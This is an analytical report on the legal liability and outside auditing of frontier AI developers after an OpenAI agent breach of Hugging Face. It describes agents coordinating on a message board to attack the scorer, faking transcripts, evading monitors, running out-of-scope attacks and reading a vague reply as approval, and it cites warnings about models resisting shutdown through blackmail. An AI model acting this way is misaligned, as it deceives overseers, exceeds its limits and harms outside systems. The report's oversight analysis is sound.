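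| Law | Does the speaker's state of mind matter? | Who can sue | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes: a reasonable statement made in good faith is lawful | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | No | The Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | No, for a claim that the company misled the public | Public prosecutors; anyone who lost money or property | Court orders and repayment; fines only in prosecutors' cases |
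| Securities Act, section 11 | Not for the company; directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably | Investors who bought shares sold under the registration statement | Damages |
| Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 10b-5 | Yes: the speaker must have known or been reckless | The Commission; investors misled when trading | Damages and fines |

### SB 53 and a developer's own framework

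California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks.

The law makes an exception for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who repeats what staff told them is probably acting in good faith. Whether the statement was reasonable may depend on what the executive asked, and on whether anyone had recently reported that a system had escaped.

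If one of the largest developers breaks its own framework by an honest mistake, it still breaks the law, because the exception covers only statements. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is small for these companies. If a pause would cost a developer $10 million a day, a $1 million fine would equal the cost of pausing for less than two and a half hours.

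Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that developers must already assess the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. On August 22, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to add more explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing. Such duties would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by using a phrase like "robust monitoring".

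### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework.

Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without all the safeguards its framework required. The group accepted that OpenAI had rated the model correctly. But according to Fortune, it said the rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release.

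OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said these extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has high hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report published with the model.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can hack but soon needs a person's help is less likely to do serious damage by itself. But OpenAI published this clarification with the release that depended on it, and a framework constrains a company very little if the company can settle each ambiguity in its own favour on launch day. The best evidence would be internal messages from before February. OpenAI has a good case if staff had always read the two conditions together, but a poor one if they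 adopted that reading when the safeguards weren't ready.

California's attorney general has announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, and in February his office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute is unresolved, so other developers don't know how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks.

The Midas Project has made similar allegations about three later releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out risk levels from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the models' system cards. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says that it assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices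 meet regulatory requirements.

This allegation is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the system cards include the levels. But OpenAI may have assigned levels without publishing them, and a court would have to decide whether the framework commits OpenAI to publishing them. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated. That omission matters more than whether OpenAI published the levels.

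After the July breach, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that OpenAI's internal research model seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical hacking ability. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, so if he is right, OpenAI may have broken it before any release. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, read the definition the same way. But an outsider would probably need OpenAI's test results to prove that the company should have declared the threshold crossed.

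### Consumer protection and California's suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer that advertised "fully isolated" testing without checking the isolation could therefore break the law even if no agent had escaped.

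California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broader. It covers unlawful business practices, including breaches of other statutes, as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. A practice can be "fraudulent" simply because it is likely to deceive the public. In January 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warned developers in published advisories that existing laws, which include the UCL, "apply to both the development and use of AI".

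On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers harms to a community or a considerable number of people. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

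If OpenAI explicitly promised constant oversight, its own published findings would contradict that promise, because its monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the breach. But the phrases "strict control" and "constant oversight" come from the state's description in the opening of the complaint. A court will want to know exactly what OpenAI said, when and to whom. A less specific statement, such as "We use monitoring throughout development", would be much easier to defend.

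The state will also have to get its chronology right. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI claimed to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the discovery began with the company's own alert on July 19. The discrepancy barely weakens the claim about misleading assurances, but OpenAI could use it to challenge the complaint.

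IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, any profits OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counts one for each of the 80 times that OpenAI reportedly admitted losing control of its agents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counts one for each Californian who saw a misleading statement, and a million did, they would owe $5 billion. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models could easily matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

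OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major developer has identified. He also pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards. His complaint about the choice of defendant may be fair, though Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But the complaint doesn't answer the charge of deception, because other companies' trouble controlling their agents wouldn't excuse false assurances from OpenAI. No court has ruled on the claims.

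### What Anthropic told investors

Nearly a third of Anthropic's IPO registration statement describes risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to keep operating. New models might also develop so quickly that Anthropic would not have enough time to evaluate them.

Some of the warnings concern the evidence that executives give to boards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives,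 and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Anthropic adds that a catastrophic AI incident may cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Victims would bear any damage beyond what the insurance and the company could pay.

Anthropic sounds more confident elsewhere than in its risk factors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to work, and it described its October incidents as having "minimal real-world impact". These statements don't contradict the risk factors, because a later model might defeat safeguards that work today. The warning about measurement comes closest to correcting a public claim, since a customer who reads that a new model is better behaved should know that the company may be getting worse at telling whether it is. Anthropic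 also expressed similar doubts outside its investor disclosures, in its 2026 Risk Report.

For the most part, though, a company's candid disclosures to investors are separate from what it tells everyone else. A company can face a lawsuit for leaving a risk out of a filing to investors but rarely for listing too many, and Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The warnings also give no probabilities. An investor can't tell from "could resist shutdown" whether a system did so in one test in ten or one in a million.

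Warnings in a securities filing also do not excuse a false claim made elsewhere. The FTC expects a company to put an important qualification close to the claim it qualifies, and few chatbot users read securities filings. Even for investors, a warning about the future does not correct a false statement about the present. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as merely possible can be misleading if it has already happened. This could matter to Anthropic, which warned that models could gain access to third parties' systems when its own models had already done so. But Anthropic had made those incidents public before it filed, so investors would struggle to argue that it hid them.

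Going public also exposes Anthropic's directors to section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue the company and its directors over a materially false registration statement without proving that anyone knew it was false. Directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This is much more demanding than the Caremark test, under which an honest but careless director is not liable. But section 11 applies only to the registration statement, and a director could check every sentence of it without ever checking a system card.

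### The suit to stop five developers

Four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

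The nonprofits rely on the companies' frankest statements, so their case is barely about false assurances. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning about insurers. They write that the defendants "are not wrong" in their claims about catastrophic risk. The nonprofits argue that companies that knowingly create such a danger without a reliable way to control it are engaging in an unfair business practice and creating a public nuisance. They cite incidents such as the Australian Medicare breach as evidence that the harm has begun.

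OpenAI can answer California's suit by pointing out that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but the nonprofits can use the same warnings as admissions in their own suit. California can also fairly reply that a general warning about the dangers of AI does not disclose that a particular sandbox has failed.

One of several weak points in the nonprofits' case is that private claimants under the UCL must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss, but only when an organisation spends the money to protect an existing mission, and not for the cost of the lawsuit itself. A children's safety group and a consumer group may not be equally able to show this.

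The requested order is also extremely broad, since it would stop five companies from developing any new models, including ones no more dangerous than those already on sale. A judge who finds that OpenAI's tests were unsafe might order something much narrower, such as better isolation or outside supervision. California judges sometimes decline to use the UCL to decide complex economic policy, and a judge may be more inclined to decline now that the Democrats who won back Congress in November are calling for regulation.

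All the incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so an order against Meta or SpaceX is harder to justify on that evidence. One of the incidents is also doubtful. The nonprofits repeat the claim that Claude bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, although the state had said more than two weeks earlier that the data were free.

Even so, the nonprofits might win something narrower or obtain internal documents that show what directors knew. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond.

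### Official inquiries

State officials acted first after the July breach. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on August 4 that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion. A preservation letter doesn't force a company to hand over records, but it makes destroying them much riskier. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information, as Sabin reported. Neither Alabama nor the 15-state group is known to have published findings.

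California also subpoenaed OpenAI, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October according to IBTimes UK. The state says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. This dispute matters for governance because external communications would reveal little about which warnings reached executives or directors. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce internal messages.

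Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the breach, under the state's law against deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The case is mainly about ChatGPT's effect on its users, but in September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They have also asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

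Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the breach can't have been the original reason. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into the breach earlier in September. Neither inquiry is known to have produced findings. Only an agency or a court can decide that a company broke the law, though a senator can publicise what the company said and knew.

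## What outside auditors and evaluators can check

Lawsuits and official inquiries mostly start after an accident. Auditors and evaluators can check a developer's assurances earlier, and can read technical records that a court might take years to obtain. An evaluator tests how a model behaves, while an auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. A developer whose model passes every test could still do badly in an audit if, for instance, nobody at the company responds to alerts.

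| Check | Access | Independence | Who pays | Who reads the result | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially any company record | Employees with their own line to the board | The company | The board | None, but the board can act |
| Testing before release | Usually one model, sometimes with internal test results | Varies; a government tester isn't the developer's supplier | Governments, donors or the developer | The developer and often the public | None in the voluntary schemes |
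| Investigation after an incident | Records the developer supplies | Outsiders, within an agreed scope | Donors or the developer | The developer and, after redactions, the public | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access to some systems and staff | Outsiders whom the developer chooses | Donors or the developer | The developer and, within limits, the public | None |
| Annual audit required by law | Set by the statute | Set by the statute | Usually the audited company | Usually the company and a regulator | Depends on the statute |

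Most outside auditors and evaluators can't order a halt, so their findings help only if they reach someone who can, in time for that person to act.

### What METR and Redwood could see

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows unusually clearly what outsiders can learn. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

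OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way overrepresents agents that joined the attack, so it can't show how common joining was. For the last visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other auditors could use the same check to test whether a company's evidence is complete without relying only on the company's word.

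The return visits led to major revisions of the report. If OpenAI had limited the investigators to two days, the public would have received a much weaker report that was just as "independent". OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but they had no right to insist on returning.

They also couldn't run the research model that had driven the breach. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. They had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. The formal period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records were from July 7 or later.

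The two sides had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether the planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, so the investigators stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redaction they noted concerned how the main model was trained and used. Readers therefore know that an explanation of the model's behaviour is incomplete, but they can't know what is missing.

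The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse it, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. They admit that these agents made errors, often accepted the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and might have lied. A model from another developer would have had less of a conflict of interest, but OpenAI might reasonably have refused to share its models' private reasoning with a competitor.

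### What the outside account added

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible, which may have come from confusing agents with the two models involved. Two misbehaving agents could be a fluke. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in, so most agents like them would probably do the same in a similar situation.

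The Decoder summarised OpenAI's July account as agents breaking in to steal a benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about the motive: the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the agents had only wanted the solutions, OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem by protecting them better. Agents that try to fool the scorer also give a board reason to doubt the test results it receives.

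The outside report quotes the models' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's technical report included almost none of it verbatim. The quotes show that the agents identified the attack as out of bounds but joined it to help their peers. Their instructions had already restricted how they could solve their tasks, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented the breach.

An auditor who checks only whether executives have been honest could still be misled by records that a model has altered. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious and meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record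 agents' activity as critical security infrastructure.

The investigators asked for the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access to the shared server on June 26. The transcript also showed the agent discovering a message board. Anyone who read it before the tests restarted on July 7 could have connected the compromised server with the agents' communication, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do.

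Agreement between the two August reports is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims.

### Government tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so it doesn't depend on developers for income. But developers give it access to their models voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

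OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra breaks restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested Astra before its release and published a less reassuring result on September 28, after the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

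A model's average failure rate can fall even as it fails more often in one kind of situation. Suppose a developer tests a new model in 20 kinds of situation and finds that, compared with the old model, the failure rate has fallen from 4% to 2% in 19 of them but risen from 6.3% to 29.2% in the last. The average falls from about 4.1% to 3.4%, so a board that sees only the average would think the new model safer.

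The attacks took place entirely in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. AISI's main worry about the result was that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. When AISI clarified that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval. The 29.2% figure might have been lower if the reply had been a clear no. AISI thought it possible that the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation, but did not claim that it would do so in 29.2% of real tasks.

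On December 1, AISI published the results of a test of whether models could take over a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

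TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that AISI had expected the test to stay useful for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks when the results came out. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public version had stronger safeguards. This is a fair reply about the risk to customers, but it is less relevant to internal use, where OpenAI has sometimes turned safeguards off.

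Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 US executive order asks developers to give the government a month's access to models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month might be enough to test a model's hacking ability but not to study how the developer uses it internally, and the order's request covers only models that developers plan to release.

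### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside scrutiny and a board committee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the promise says "or", a company could keep it by having an evaluator test one model, without letting anyone check the company's escalation procedures.

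Evaluators embedded in a company could see more. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they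 would with colleagues.

Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest one, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, so the company can suppress their criticism even if they are called independent evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge:

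| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
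| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

According to thezvi, evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over criticism based only on people's memories, which may have included the May observations.

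Evaluators also rely on staff being willing to talk. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communication with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the dismissals may tell evaluators less.

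In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after spending three weeks trying to defeat it. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found some. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers could read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They could therefore judge whether the missing passages changed the conclusions, which ordinary readers can't do.

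### Internal audits and levels of assurance

Without waiting for outsiders, a board can use internal auditors, who work for the company but check whether its controls function. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) bases its proposal on the Three Lines Model, a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk. Under this model, the people who run an activity manage its risks, specialists such as a safety team advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and provide assurance to the board.

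At OpenAI, an internal auditor could have planted a false alert in April and timed how long it took to reach someone with the authority to stop a test. This might have exposed the weak escalation process before any agent got out. Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. An auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive may not be much of a second route to the board.

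*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how an internal audit team could balance independence against protecting secrets, and how often it should report. A company could, for instance, hire outsiders for some audits and use employees for the most sensitive ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an outside audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considers Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

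The METR and Redwood investigation is hard to place on this scale because the investigators had very deep access to raw transcripts but did not cover most of the organisation. The kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues want would also cover internal use, governance records and interviews with staff. The board would receive the full, unredacted report, so directors would no longer depend entirely on executives' summaries.

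The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions should expire when an important assumption stops being true. An audit in April might have approved OpenAI's tests on the assumption that agents couldn't reach the internet without permission. The May observations would have cancelled that approval, provided somebody reported them to the auditor.

Legislators have also taken up auditing. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, while two California bills deal more with the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report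 their misconduct. The register would help customers identify auditors, but wouldn't establish what a good audit contains.

### Which checks could have caught the warnings

Pre-release testing would not have covered the internal research model behind the breach. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, reported an unusual amount of cheating. That was a useful warning about one of the two models, but METR did not check whether OpenAI's own test environments could contain it.

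METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a broader outside assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on March 16, and METR published the report on May 19, a week before an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board. Even a very good report could not have included this activity, because staff had not yet noticed it.

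An annual audit would also probably have missed the 46 days between May 26 and the start of the breach on July 11. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had a 13% chance (46/365) of arriving in that period, and visits every 91 days would have raised the chance to about 51%. Even an auditor who arrived in that period would still have had to ask the right team.

An internal auditor who automatically received every incident record would have had a better chance to act in early July. They could have read the June 27 and July 5 records together, connected the message board with the compromised server, and asked for the restart to wait. In May, the auditor could have acted only if the team had written something down or talked to them.

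An embedded evaluator seems the most likely to have caught the May warning. With access like METR's at Anthropic, an evaluator might have heard about the message board over lunch or read about it in the company's chat. Under OpenAI's November terms, METR might have found the behaviour in its training-run samples, but only if they came from the right run. In either case, the evaluator would have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to stop the work.

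Investigations usually come too late to help with the incident that triggers them, but the July 5 incident could have triggered one. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious cases. The Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. OpenAI would probably not have kept its tests paused for that long over what looked like a compromised server, but an outsider could have asked for the key transcript on the first day.

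### Secrets, standards and money

Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or help attackers. This is reasonable, since METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testers can also lose control of the models they test, as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI has described third-party tests in which its models reached the public internet.

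These risks are a reason to restrict where evaluators read the most sensitive records, but not which questions they may ask. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only on site, to a few auditors under strict confidentiality. The hardest cases involve secret information that is itself evidence about the risk. For example, METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, although architecture may affect how well anyone can monitor a model's reasoning.

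A second objection is that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluating systems of many agents is "a mess", and Alex Mallen of Redwood doubted that results reveal much beyond the tested settings. This is a strong objection to an auditor certifying that a model is safe, but it matters much less when the auditor checks whether an alert reached a manager, who approved a restart or how many tests the monitors covered. Auditors in other industries have answered such questions for decades, and they were the ones that mattered most at OpenAI between May and July.

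There are also very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a security specialist, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a complete audit, but six people who choose their own samples could still catch a misleading summary, especially if executives can't predict which records the evaluators will read.

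Conflicts of interest from payment may be harder to fix. One of Anthropic's embedded evaluators is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Accenture may do excellent work, but a severe report could cost it much more than its evaluation fee.

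METR refuses payment for its assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still depends on developers for access and free use of their models. Donations may also be too unreliable to pay for regular audits of every large developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before auditors take jobs at companies they have audited, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Many of them work for organisations that conduct or promote such audits. This gives them an interest in the audit market, but it doesn't make the safeguards less useful.

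At present, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and have an independent body assign the auditors. The industry would still pay the auditors, but no developer could punish an unwelcome report by hiring someone else the next year.
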